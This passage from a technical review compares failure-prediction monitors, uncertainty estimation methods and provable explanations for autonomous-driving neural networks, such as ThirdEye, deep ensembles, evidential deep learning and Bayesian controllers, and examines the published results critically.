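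The near-perfect recall on mutated networks needs some caution, because Stocco and colleagues set the thresholds and measured false alarms on sunny laps by the unmutated DAVE-2. If a mutated network produced unusual heatmaps all the way round the track, the alarm would sound constantly, and every failure would count as a correct prediction. The spike before the missed bend shows that this did not happen in that case, but the test includes no count of alarms while mutated networks were driving safely.

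### Ensembles enter the comparison

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on the same recordings. Their uncertainty score was the spread of the steering angles across an ensemble's networks or across dropout passes. They fitted a Gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving, as the earlier monitors do, and compared the results with those of SelfOracle and the change-based version of ThirdEye.

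They counted 265 failures. The averages were:

| Monitor | Threshold (percentile of normal driving) | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 99.9 | 78% | 94% | 90 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 99.9 | 79% | 96% | 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 99.9 | 96% | 94% | 94 |
| Dropout, 32 to 128 passes | 99 | 36–37% | 88–92% | 73–76 |
| SelfOracle | 99 | 60% | 79% | 75 |
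| ThirdEye | 95 | 24% | 88% | 66 |

Ensembles clearly performed best overall, and five networks did nearly as well as fifty. More dropout passes did not help. ThirdEye's recall was about as high as dropout's and higher than SelfOracle's, but its false alarms gave it the lowest F3.

In the most severe weather, however, SelfOracle scored 92, while the ensembles of five and ten networks scored 87. Only the ensemble of fifty did better than SelfOracle, with 100. SelfOracle did worse on the mutated networks, scoring 57 to ThirdEye's 84. This fits their designs, because severe weather changes the image the network receives, while a mutation changes the network.

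Small ensembles were also the fastest. Without a graphics card, an ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and an ensemble of fifty took 17.7. SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds, and dropout took from 13.6 with 32 passes to 46.9 with 128. Grewal and colleagues report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than ensembles. If they meant the smallest ensemble, ThirdEye needed about a quarter of a second per image, which is too slow for a camera that takes ten images a second. ThirdEye also used 7.3 GB of memory, compared with 1.4 GB for the ensemble of fifty. Each copy of DAVE-2 takes up less than 5 MB, so an ensemble of the much larger networks in current driving systems would need far more computing resources.

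### Why ThirdEye scored 85 and then 66

ThirdEye's average F3 was 85 in the first comparison and 66 in the second, while SelfOracle's rose from 57 to 75. Their ranking reversed even though the recordings came from the same collection.

One reason is that Grewal and colleagues changed the detection windows. The earlier evaluation used windows of 15 images, but different computers had recorded at different frame rates. Fifteen images last 1.5 seconds at ten images a second but only half a second at thirty, so the monitors had more time to catch some failures than others. For the new evaluation, they calculated the actual frame rate of each recording and made every window the same length in seconds. This change may also account for part of the drop from 349 failures to 265.

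SelfOracle's threshold also changed, from the 95th to the 99th percentile of normal driving, which helps explain why its precision rose from 31% to 60% while its recall fell from 86% to 79%. ThirdEye's threshold stayed at the 95th percentile, so it can't explain ThirdEye's decline. The main remaining explanations are the windows and the changed set of failures, but nobody has tested how much each contributed. ThirdEye declined most in mild weather, where its F3 fell from 80 to 47.

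The change in scoring lowered ThirdEye's result by 19 points, not much less than the 24 to 28 points that separate it from the ensembles. The ensembles' lead is probably real, since they beat ThirdEye on all three sets of recordings, but its size depends on how researchers score the alarms. Comparing ThirdEye's original 85 with the ensembles' 90 to 94 would be misleading because they were scored differently.

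The choice of threshold also helped the ensembles somewhat. Grewal and colleagues tried five thresholds for each monitor and reported the one with the best F3 on the same failures. They also tried ensembles of 13 sizes and dropout with many settings, but only one version of ThirdEye. A monitor tested with more settings is more likely to score well by luck. The effect is probably small here, because the ensembles scored well at every threshold.

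The signals also came from different networks. ThirdEye used heatmaps of the original DAVE-2, but an ensemble needs several networks, so Grewal and colleagues trained new ones. They describe training them on sunny recordings and keeping only those that could drive several laps without leaving the track. For the recordings of mutated networks, the ensemble therefore seems to have consisted of healthy networks processing images from a damaged network's drive. Their disagreement would then reflect how unfamiliar the view was to a healthy network rather than the damaged network's own uncertainty.

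In a real car, an ensemble that monitors a separate driving network would be a different product from an ensemble that drives, though not necessarily a worse one. If the heatmap comes from the driving network and the uncertainty estimate comes from separately trained networks, the two signals should be less likely to fail together than if both came from one network. The networks still share their training data, so they could have the same gaps.

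### What the pair could have caught

Neither comparison includes a count of the failures that only one monitor caught. Stocco and colleagues examined some of the disagreements and published the example of the missed bend. Grewal and colleagues published only each monitor's own totals. They do not expect combining dropout with ThirdEye or SelfOracle to beat an ensemble, because the combination needs more computing power. But the computing power a monitor needs does not affect which failures it catches, and they did not test any combination, including ThirdEye with an ensemble, which would be more interesting.

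The published recalls still set bounds on the joint recall. The next table works them out for the ensemble of ten networks and ThirdEye:

| Condition | Ensemble recall | ThirdEye recall | Possible gain over the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all conditions | 96% | 88% | 0 to 4 points |
| Mild weather, 3 seconds ahead | 79% | 62% | 0 to 21 points |
| Mutated networks, 3 seconds ahead | 87% | 91% | 4 to 13 points |

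On average, adding ThirdEye to the ensemble could improve detection very little, because the ensemble already catches nearly every failure. There is more room for improvement in the harder conditions. When predicting failures three seconds ahead in mild weather, the ensemble missed 21% of them, and ThirdEye might have caught any share of those, from none to all. If the two monitors' misses were independent, the pair would have caught 92% of the failures, 13 points more than the ensemble alone.

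On the mutated networks, ThirdEye's recall three seconds ahead was higher than the ensemble's, so it must have caught some failures that the ensemble missed, at least 4% of the total. Compared with the ensembles of five and fifty networks, which each caught 81%, the minimum is 10%. This is the best evidence in the series that a heatmap can catch failures that an uncertainty estimate misses. But it applies only at the published thresholds, and ThirdEye's was much looser. With a looser threshold, the ensemble might have caught the same failures.

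Any extra detections gained by adding ThirdEye to the ensemble would come with many false alarms. For every 100 failures of mutated networks, ThirdEye catches 91 three seconds ahead, and its precision of 41% implies about 131 false alarms. The ensemble of ten catches 87 with no false alarms. If the two together caught all 100, their precision would be about 43% and their F3 about 88, compared with an F3 of 87 for the ensemble alone. If they caught only 91, their F3 would drop to about 80.

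In mild weather, even in the best case, the pair would score lower than the ensemble alone. ThirdEye's precision three seconds ahead was 10%, so catching 62 of 100 failures would come with about 560 false alarms. With that many false alarms, a pair that caught every failure would have an F3 score of about 64, well below the ensemble's 79. These figures are approximate because they start from published averages, but F3 already penalizes false alarms less than most measures do.

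The problem would be worse on the road, where failures are rare. With one-second windows, a false-alarm rate of 5% means about 180 false alarms in an hour of normal driving. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile, which the ensembles used, would produce about four. A stricter threshold for ThirdEye would reduce its false alarms, but it would also catch fewer failures, and nobody has published how many of the failures it still caught would be ones the ensemble misses.

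Researchers might be able to answer that question without any new drives. Both teams have released their code and data, so others could set the ensemble, ThirdEye and the two combined to the same false-alarm rate and record which failures each one detects.

### A weaker result for ensembles, and a test on a real rover

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) reused the ThirdEye recordings in *MARMOT* and got a much worse result for ensembles. Their own monitor, MarMot, slightly alters the camera image, checks whether the steering angle changes as it should, and raises an alarm if the discrepancy is large. For example, if it mirrors the image, a left turn should become an equally sharp right turn.

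They compared it with SelfOracle, dropout and an ensemble of ten networks on 65 failures from bad weather or darkness and 180 from mutated networks. They did not run ThirdEye, and they criticized how much computation it needs. The ensemble detected 26% of the weather and darkness failures and 22% of the mutation failures. Grewal and colleagues later reported recalls above 90% for an ensemble of the same size.

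The threshold rule explains some of the difference. Ayerdi and colleagues set each threshold 10% above the highest score in a sample of normal driving, so a single unusually high score in that sample could make an alarm very hard to trigger. The ensemble raised no false alarms on normal driving in the simulator, which suggests its threshold was too high.

But the threshold can't fully explain the ensemble's poor performance, because its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was only 0.42 on the mutated networks, below the 0.5 that guessing would give. One possible cause is that the ensemble for each mutation consisted of ten networks that Ayerdi and colleagues had trained with the same fault. Networks that share a fault can agree on the wrong steering angle. The later ensembles seem to have contained healthy networks instead. No experiment has compared the two arrangements directly,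 but the difference matters when an ensemble is used as a monitor, because an undiscovered mistake in the training data would normally affect every member.

Ayerdi and colleagues also tested the monitors on a small, physical four-wheeled rover that followed coloured tape around an indoor floor at up to 0.4 metres per second. They corrupted the camera image with noise or artificial fog, damaged the steering network, and changed the surroundings by covering the tape, shining a flashlight or placing an obstacle. On two circuits, the ensemble detected 31% and 37% of the failures from corrupted images and 53% and 33% of those from damaged networks. On each circuit, it detected only one in nine failures from changed surroundings. MarMot's mirror test did better in most cases and detected every failure from damaged networks.

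In the rover experiment, Ayerdi and colleagues also counted alarms during laps in which a slightly damaged network stayed on the track, a check that the ThirdEye tests lack. The ensemble raised an alarm in 43% of these laps on one circuit and 13% on the other, compared with 7% and 3% for an undamaged network. The mirror test raised an alarm in 53% and 23% of the laps with a damaged network. These monitors were often detecting that the network was faulty, which is useful to know before approval, rather than that it was about to leave the track. ThirdEye's high recall on mutated networks could also partly reflect the detection of faulty networks.

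Computing time was also a bigger problem on the rover than on a desktop computer. The rover took ten images a second, which left 0.1 seconds to process each one. The ensemble of ten needed slightly longer than that, and dropout with 16 passes needed 0.175 seconds. A heatmap averaged over 20 noisy copies would probably have been even slower.

A rover on a taped floor and DAVE-2, which only steers, both have simpler tasks than a car in traffic. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers more demanding systems, including the end-to-end planner VAD, with 61,432 samples in all. It tests whether adding signals from inside a network improves on simpler ones, such as features of the planned path, and finds no statistically clear gain. Its internal signals are the network's own activations, so the result applies to heatmaps and ensembles only by analogy. Unlike the steering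 experiments, though, the audit measures what a signal adds to alarms already in use.

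## A model that attaches uncertainty to its actions and its reasons

The steering monitors reduced each heatmap to a single alarm score and discarded what it showed about the scene. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles*, by Shihong Ling and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh, instead presents a network that takes a dashcam image and outputs the possible actions, the reasons that apply, and an uncertainty for each action and each reason. However, Ling and colleagues measured only whether the actions and reasons were correct. They did not check whether the uncertainty was higher for the incorrect ones, so they did not test whether pairing uncertainty with reasons can catch failures.

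### Four actions and 21 reasons

The network builds on one that Xu, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), along with the dataset, BDD-OIA. They selected 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowd workers marked which of four actions were possible (moving forward, stopping or slowing down, going left, and going right) and which of 21 reasons applied, such as "traffic light is green" or "solid line on the left". Several actions can be correct at once, because a driver who goes straight might also have been free to change lanes.

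Xu and colleagues' network uses only the last frame of each clip and works in three steps:

1. An object detector proposes regions of the image that may contain something relevant, and also supplies features of the scene as a whole.
2. A selector scores each region in the context of the scene and keeps the ten with the highest scores.
3. The final layers turn these regions into four action outputs and 21 reason outputs.

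Training the network to give reasons made its actions more accurate. The F1 score for actions, which weights precision and recall equally, rose from 0.675 to 0.734.

But step 3 produces the actions and the reasons side by side, and nothing makes the action depend on the reason. The stated reason may therefore not be the real one, as with the car that stopped for brake lights but displayed a message about a red light. Comparing the network's reasons with the annotators' labels tests only whether the reasons are plausible. The selected regions also explain less than they appear to. When Xu and colleagues had the network use ten random regions instead, the F1 for actions fell only to 0.709, and the F1 for reasons fell from 0.422 to 0.413.

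### Belief, evidence and the Beta distribution

Ling and colleagues estimate uncertainty using evidential deep learning. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced this method as a less computationally demanding alternative to running many networks. An evidential network needs one pass per image. For each possible answer, it outputs an amount of evidence, zero or greater, instead of a probability.

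Each action or reason has two possible answers, present or absent. If e₁ and e₂ are the amounts of evidence for them, the other quantities follow:

- Strength: S = e₁ + e₂ + 2
- Belief in each answer: b₁ = e₁/S and b₂ = e₂/S
- Uncertainty: u = 2/S

The two beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. The evidence also defines a Beta distribution, a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1, with parameters e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1. With no evidence this is Beta(1,1), which is flat, so every probability is equally likely. More evidence makes the curve narrower.

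In Ling and colleagues' example, the belief in one answer is 0.6, the belief in the other is 0, and the uncertainty is 0.4. The strength is 2/0.4 = 5, the evidence for the first answer is 5 × 0.6 = 3, and the distribution is Beta(4,1). Its mean, the expected probability of the first answer, is 4/5 = 0.8. This is higher than the belief of 0.6 because the mean divides the uncertainty equally between the two answers.

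The same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence:

| Evidence for and against | Distribution | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Beta(1,1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 0 | Beta(4,1) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 39 and 9 | Beta(40,10) | 0.04 | 0.8 |

An ordinary network would output 0.8 in both of the last two cases. In the second row, the uncertainty is epistemic because the network has little evidence. In the third, it is aleatoric because the network has plenty of evidence, but some of it conflicts. Ling and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty with u and aleatoric uncertainty with the entropy of the expected probability. Entropy is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split, and a probability of 0.8 has an entropy of 0.72 bits.

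### The loss function and a probable misprint

Such networks usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability they assign to the true answer. An evidential network has a distribution for p rather than a single value, so Ling and colleagues minimize the average of −log p over that distribution.

Suppose the distribution is Beta(α, β), with α belonging to the true answer. Its density is p^(α−1) (1−p)^(β−1) / B(α, β), where B(α, β) is the integral of the numerator from 0 to 1. Differentiating that integral with respect to α puts an extra factor of log p inside it, so the average of log p is the derivative of log B(α, β). Since B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β), and the digamma function ψ is the derivative of log Γ, the loss is:

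E[−log p] = ψ(S) − ψ(α), where S = α + β

Sensoy and colleagues give the same formula. For positive whole numbers, ψ(n+1) = ψ(n) + 1/n, so the loss is easy to calculate by hand. With Beta(4,1), the loss is 1/4 if the favoured answer is true and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, if it is false.

Ling and colleagues print the formula as ψ(log S − log α). With S = 5 and α = 4, this gives about −4.74, but an average of −log p cannot be negative. The printed version seems to mix the correct formula with log S − log α, another loss that Sensoy and colleagues discuss. It is probably a misprint, since Ling and colleagues describe the correct loss in words, but only their code could confirm that.

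Sensoy and colleagues tried the correct formula and found that it produced excessively high beliefs, so they chose a loss based on squared errors instead. They also added a penalty that pushes evidence for wrong answers towards zero. Ling and colleagues use the rejected loss and do not mention the penalty.

### Using uncertainty to guide training

Ling and colleagues train the network once in the ordinary way, calculate its uncertainties on the training images, and then train it further.

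Reweighting gives more weight to images that the network got wrong, or got right with high epistemic uncertainty. It gives less weight to images with very high aleatoric uncertainty, on the grounds that the images themselves may be poor. This could be a problem on the road, where correct decisions may matter most in scenes that are hard to read. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that their network handles such images badly, but they don't connect this with the reweighting.

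Augmentation adds copies of images with altered brightness, contrast or colour, or with added noise. These changes are random in the first round of training. In the second round, the network trains on each image it is uncertain about, alongside the altered copy that makes it most uncertain. The changes have to stay small, because a strong colour shift could turn a red traffic light purple.

### What the scores show

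Ling and colleagues removed duplicates and images with missing annotations from BDD-OIA. This left about half of the dataset, with 7,946 images for training, 1,118 for validation and 2,236 for testing. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses 22,835 BDD-OIA images. The smaller dataset makes scores hard to compare across papers. The original network had an F1 of 0.734 for actions on the full dataset, but only 0.665 when Ling and colleagues retrained it on theirs.

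Their main results, as F1 scores, were:

| Version | Actions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, retrained | 0.665 | 0.452 |
| Evidential outputs | 0.707 | 0.595 |
| Evidential outputs, random augmentation | 0.703 | 0.581 |
| The same, with a separate selector for each action | 0.707 | 0.599 |
| The same, with reweighting instead | 0.724 | 0.602 |
| The same, with separate selectors and reweighting | 0.727 | 0.603 |
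| The same, with uncertainty-guided augmentation as well | 0.716 | 0.599 |

Switching to evidential outputs accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the reasons. Recall for reasons rose from 40.6% to 61.3%, while precision fell from 71.2% to 65.7%, so the network gave more of the correct reasons, but a larger share of the reasons it gave were wrong. Lowering the original network's threshold for reporting a reason might have produced a similar shift, but Ling and colleagues did not report that comparison.

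Reweighting helped the actions most, especially turns and lane changes. With reweighting and separate selectors, F1 reached 0.546 for going left and 0.544 for going right, up from 0.456 and 0.417 with the original network. Uncertainty-guided augmentation slightly lowered both overall scores. Differences of a few thousandths mean little here because the results include no measure of variation between training runs.

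Some of the other figures look wrong. The reported precision for actions is between 23% and 28%, but 28% precision would limit F1 to 0.44 even with perfect recall. Ling and colleagues may have calculated precision differently from F1, or the table may contain an error. Their text also gives 80.0% as the highest recall for actions, while the table includes a version with 82.9%.

Ling and colleagues looked for case studies among the individual images that the weaker version got wrong. In a dark scene, two versions selected the same objects, but only the one with augmentation gave the right actions and reasons. In another scene, separate selectors led the network to give priority to a bus turning on the right. The failures they show include the network mistaking cars in other lanes for cars in its own. Neither the captions nor the discussion gives an uncertainty figure for any of these images,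 so it is unclear whether high uncertainty would have exposed the lane mistake.

The evaluation includes no calibration figures and no count of wrong actions with high uncertainty. The network also never drove, even in simulation, so nobody knows which of its errors would have led to a crash. Researchers could use the same 2,236 test images to compare an alarm triggered by uncertainty about the actions with one triggered by uncertainty about the reasons. They could then check whether the result holds on nu-AR, a smaller dataset of 1,502 images with the same numbers of actions and reasons.

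### Whether the uncertainty measures ignorance

Such a test matters more because several researchers have argued that evidential networks don't measure epistemic uncertainty properly. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, called the version that predicts quantities such as distances "a heuristic rather than an exact uncertainty quantification". Later criticism also covers the classification version, which Ling and colleagues use.

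The loss function pushes the network to output ever more evidence during training, even without more data. Suppose that moving forward is possible in 80% of a group of scenes that the network cannot distinguish. Beta(4,1) and Beta(40,10) both give the right probability, but the average loss is 0.62 for the first and 0.51 for the second. More evidence lowers the loss further, towards 0.50, so in theory the uncertainty falls to zero everywhere.

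A penalty for departing from Beta(1,1) stops this, but it creates another problem. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a wide class of these methods, the distribution the network is trained to match doesn't depend on how much data it has seen. For a yes-or-no output with the cross-entropy loss above and a penalty of weight λ, their result implies:

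u = 2 / (2 + 1/λ)

If λ is 0.125, the ideal uncertainty is 0.2 for every scene like those in the training data, whether the model was trained on ten thousand images or ten million. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but here its level depends on λ, a setting the engineers chose.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the uncertainty estimates are meaningful only relative to each other. They can indicate that one image is less familiar than another, but not how uncertain the network should be about either. An alarm needs only a useful ranking, because engineers can set its threshold on normal driving. Quoting an uncertainty of 0.4 as a measured quantity in a safety case, or displaying it to a passenger, would be much harder to justify.

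Defenders mostly accept the theory and rely on practical results. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which concerns clicks on search results, agrees that in theory training does not lead to the right distribution, but argues that stopping training early and rewarding the network for spreading its confidence can still give a useful proxy. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) proposes a modified method that learns from all training examples.

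Shen and colleagues instead attribute the practical success of evidential networks to their acting as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. They propose measuring the variation among models with a bootstrap, which resamples the data, and then training one evidential network to reproduce that variation. They report better results, but the extra models require some of the computation that evidential networks were attractive for avoiding.

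### Right actions based on wrong concepts

Uncertainty about reasons would be most valuable when the model chooses the correct action with high confidence but for the wrong reason. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation on BDD-OIA. The network first detects concepts, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and then applies fixed rules, for instance that the car must stop for either one.

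Unlike Ling and colleagues' network, this model calculates the action from the concepts. But the training data give only the correct actions, not the correct concepts. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light still stops correctly, so training doesn't correct the mislabeling. The error would matter if engineers later added a rule that lets the car pass red lights in an emergency.

The network had an F1 of 72% for actions but only 34% for concepts, and it was highly confident about those concepts. Its calibration error for the concepts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.84, and a standard ensemble lowered it only to 0.79. BEARS, the method that Marconato and colleagues propose, trains an ensemble whose members must get the actions right but disagree as much as possible about the concepts. If one member labels pedestrians as red lights and another labels red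 lights as pedestrians, their disagreement exposes the confusion. BEARS reduced the error to 0.58.

An error of 0.58 is still very large, and part of the reduction could come from uniformly lower confidence. However, a test on handwritten digits suggests that BEARS lowers confidence selectively. The network had to add pairs of digits, and the training sums determined the meaning of only the digit zero. BEARS gave high uncertainty for the other digits but not for zero. In the same test, the network's confidence in its sums was well calibrated even though most of its concepts were wrong, so an alarm based on confidence in the final answer would have missed the problem. This is good evidence for checking uncertainty about reasons separately, although Marconato and colleagues measured calibration and did not count the failures an alarm would catch.

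### A map that shows where the car is unsure

In Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, the explanation is a map. Their end-to-end planner uses only cameras and draws the road from above, marking each spot as drivable, not drivable or uncertain. For each spot, the network outputs an average score and a spread for every type of surface. It draws random samples from these and averages the resulting probabilities to get p, the probability that the car can drive there. With H for the entropy of p, the safety score is:

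safety = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

The score is 0.95 when p is 0.99, 0.71 when p is 0.9, and about 0.50 when p is 0.6. Each candidate path gets the score of its least safe spot, and the planner discards any path that crosses a non-drivable spot. The map therefore directly affects the decision, which the reasons from Ling and colleagues' network don't necessarily do. However, H depends only on p, so the map holds one number per spot rather than a prediction and a separate measure of uncertainty.

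Ryu and colleagues tested the planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives that scores planned paths for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. On a selection of difficult and safety-critical scenes, the planner scored 69.7 out of 100. The best competing system, which also used lidar, scored 67.3, and human drivers scored 89.7.

They also tested the parts separately:

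| Version | Score on difficult scenes |
|---|---|
| Camera-only planner | 59.7 |
| With the map, no uncertainty | 66.6 |
| With the map and uncertainty | 69.2 |
| With the map and a lane-keeping rule, no uncertainty | 67.8 |
| With all three | 69.7 |

The readable map alone added about 7 points, and uncertainty added 2 to 3 more. These gains are in planning, not in detecting failures, and Ryu and colleagues did not test whether people could use the map to spot mistakes. Other traffic in NAVSIM does not react to the car. The uncertainty is purely aleatoric, so the map can reflect a camera's poor view of a distant kerb but not gaps in the network's training.

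## Bayesian controllers with statistical guarantees, and explanations with proofs

An evidential network's uncertainty is hard to quote in a safety case because it partly reflects a setting that the engineers chose. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI Applications*, Falconmore (2022) looked for probabilities with a known margin of error and explanations that a computer can prove. She tested the probabilities on a simulated car and the explanations on film reviews and tweets. She also combined the two approaches on film reviews, handwritten digits and traffic signs, but never on a driving model, so her experiments provide evidence only about uncertainty for driving.

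### A controller with a distribution over its weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Engineers choose a prior distribution, and training updates it to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the training data. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior defines an ordinary network, so repeated draws can give different steering angles for the same image.

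Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, compared three approximations. (Falconmore was the main author, under the name Michelmore.)

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo builds a long chain of weight samples that gradually approaches the true posterior. It assumes nothing about the posterior's shape, but it is slow.
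- Variational inference fits a normal distribution to the weights and draws samples from that.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units on each pass.

Their controller was a modified PilotNet, the later name for the DAVE-2 steering network. It took 64 × 48 pixel greyscale images and chose one of several ranges of steering angle. Only the last few layers were Bayesian. The earlier layers, which extract features from the image, had fixed weights, so the uncertainty estimate can't reflect gaps in what they learned. If they miss an obstacle, the controller will steer as though the road were clear, whichever weights are drawn for the later layers.

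Michelmore and colleagues defined two probabilities. One, decision confidence, is the probability that a random draw of the weights gives a steering angle within ε of the one the controller chose. In the earlier obstacle example, the angles were −10, −9, 10, 11 and 13 degrees. If ε is 2 degrees, steering at the average of 3 degrees has a confidence of 0, because none of the five angles is close enough. Steering at 11 degrees has a confidence of 0.6, because three are. The variance is 105.2 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the decision.

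Probabilistic safety is the probability that the car stays within a safe set of states, such as its own lane, at every step up to a time limit. Estimating it requires complete simulated drives, because each steering command changes the next image.

Only the second is a measure of safety, because decision confidence would be 1 even on the sharp bend where five networks agreed on the wrong steering angle.

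### How many samples the guarantee needs

Each simulated drive is either safe or unsafe, and each draw of the weights is either within ε or not. Engineers can therefore estimate both probabilities by counting. For n independent trials, a standard concentration bound limits the chance that the estimate is off by more than θ:

P(|estimate − true value| > θ) ≤ 2e^(−2nθ²)

Setting the right-hand side to a chosen risk γ and solving for n gives the required sample size:

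n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, θ and γ are both 0.05. Dividing ln 40, which is about 3.689, by 0.005 gives 737.8, so the engineers need 738 drives. If 664 of them are safe, the estimated probability of a safe drive is 0.90, and the true probability lies between 0.85 and 0.95 with 95% confidence.

Halving the error to 0.025 takes 2,952 drives, while reducing the risk tenfold to 0.005 takes only 1,199. The number of drives doesn't depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the scene. Engineers also know this number before they start, so they can run the drives in parallel.

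The bound is much less useful for rare failures. Estimating a failure probability to within 1 in 10,000 would take about 184 million drives. A tighter calculation is possible when no drive fails, but a car that fails on one drive in 250 still has about a 5% chance of completing 738 drives without a failure.

The guarantee also applies only to the conditions the simulator samples. If simulated rain doesn't look like real rain, or simulated pedestrians never step out from behind a van, running more simulated drives will make the estimated probability more precise but not more accurate for real roads.

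### The roundabout

Michelmore and colleagues ran their experiments in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In one test, the car started about 10 metres before a roundabout and had to take the first exit without crossing set boundaries. All the training data came from clear weather at noon. These were the estimated probabilities of a safe drive, with the breakdown by weather from Falconmore:

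| Controller | Clear | Afternoon | Rain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The overall figures have a margin of error of 0.05, though Michelmore and colleagues don't state the confidence level. The dropout controller was perfect in the weather it had trained in and failed every time in rain. The researchers suggest using such results to decide what training data to collect next. They expect retraining in all weathers to fix the problem, but they did not try it.

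The figures count all departures from the safe area equally, even though the variational controller mostly failed by drifting into the centre lane of the roundabout, while the Hamiltonian one hit the kerb and the side wall. The table only counts unsafe drives and doesn't use the controllers' uncertainty, so engineers could produce the same table for an ordinary network.

### Warnings before a collision

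The uncertainty estimates mattered in another test, in which a stationary vehicle blocked the road 40 metres ahead. Michelmore and colleagues first let the controllers drive without any safeguard and watched how the uncertainty changed on the approach. They then used what they saw to set three warnings:

- If decision confidence was below 0.6, the car braked and asked the operator to take over.
- If it was between 0.6 and 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator.
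- If it was 0.7 or more but mutual information was above 0.45, the car slowed down.

Mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If half the draws predict left with certainty and half predict right with certainty, it is 1 bit. If every draw gives even odds, it is 0, because all the draws give the same prediction.

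Mutual information rose sharply as the variational controller approached the obstacle. On a stretch of road not used in training, the controller's estimated safety was 0.00 without warnings and 0.90 with them. On the training road, its estimated safety was 1.00 with warnings on, and it issued no takeover requests to the operator. These estimates have a margin of 0.05.

This is a large improvement, and because it was measured over whole drives, it is stronger evidence than a correlation between uncertainty and error on recorded images. However, Michelmore and colleagues set the thresholds after watching earlier runs of the scenario. They also report no drives with the warnings on an unfamiliar road without an obstacle, so a car that stopped on every unfamiliar road would have scored just as well. The rise in mutual information near the obstacle suggests that the car was not reacting only to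 the unfamiliar road, but only drives without an obstacle could show how often it stops for a false alarm.

Falconmore adds that the Hamiltonian controller began warning about 20 metres before a collision. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in 1.5 seconds, which may be enough for automatic braking but leaves an operator very little time to take over. She concludes that dropout may underestimate uncertainty too much for this purpose, and that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for large datasets. She considers variational inference the most suitable of the three.

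### The cheapest explanation that fixes a decision

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, developed the explanations in the thesis, with Falconmore among the co-authors. An optimal robust explanation is the cheapest set of input features that fixes the prediction, however the other features vary within a stated bound. For a model M, an input x and a set of features E, they look for the E with the lowest total cost such that:

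M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ that matches x on E and stays within the bound elsewhere

If every feature has a penalty of 1, this is the smallest such set. The engineers can assign higher penalties to features they would rather leave out, such as punctuation. A solution always exists, because the prediction cannot change when the whole input is held fixed.

Here is a made-up example with three features, each between 0 and 1. The car stops if this score is above zero:

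score = 3 × red light + 2 × brake lights ahead + wet road − 4

All three features are 1, so the score is 2 and the car stops. Suppose that features outside the explanation can fall by up to 0.6. The search for an explanation could go as follows:

| Features held fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.6 | The car may go if all three features change |
| Brake lights | −0.4 | It may go if the red light and wet road change |
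| Wet road | −1.0 | It may go if the red light and brake lights change |
| Red light | 0.2 | It always stops |

Each failed attempt produces a counterexample, and a valid explanation must include at least one of the features that changed in it. Otherwise the same changes could still alter the decision. The algorithm therefore always tries the lowest-cost set that includes a changed feature from every counterexample so far. After three failures, the red light is the only feature that changed in all three counterexamples. Because the algorithm never skips a lower-cost candidate, the first set that passes is optimal.

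In this example, finding the lowest score takes only arithmetic. Most neural networks are harder to check because they contain ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. A verifier, such as the Marabou program that La Malfa and colleagues used, encodes each ReLU as two cases, then either finds a permitted input that changes the decision or proves that there is none. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, though verifiers can rule out many at once.

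### Sufficient reasons and necessary ones

Such a proof gives much stronger assurance of faithfulness than a convincing heatmap, but it shows only that the features are sufficient for the decision. In the example, holding the brake lights and the wet road fixed also guarantees a stop, with a lowest score of 0.2, so the car would stop even if the red light alone faded by 0.6. An engineer who read "red light" as the reason might wrongly conclude that the car was relying on it.

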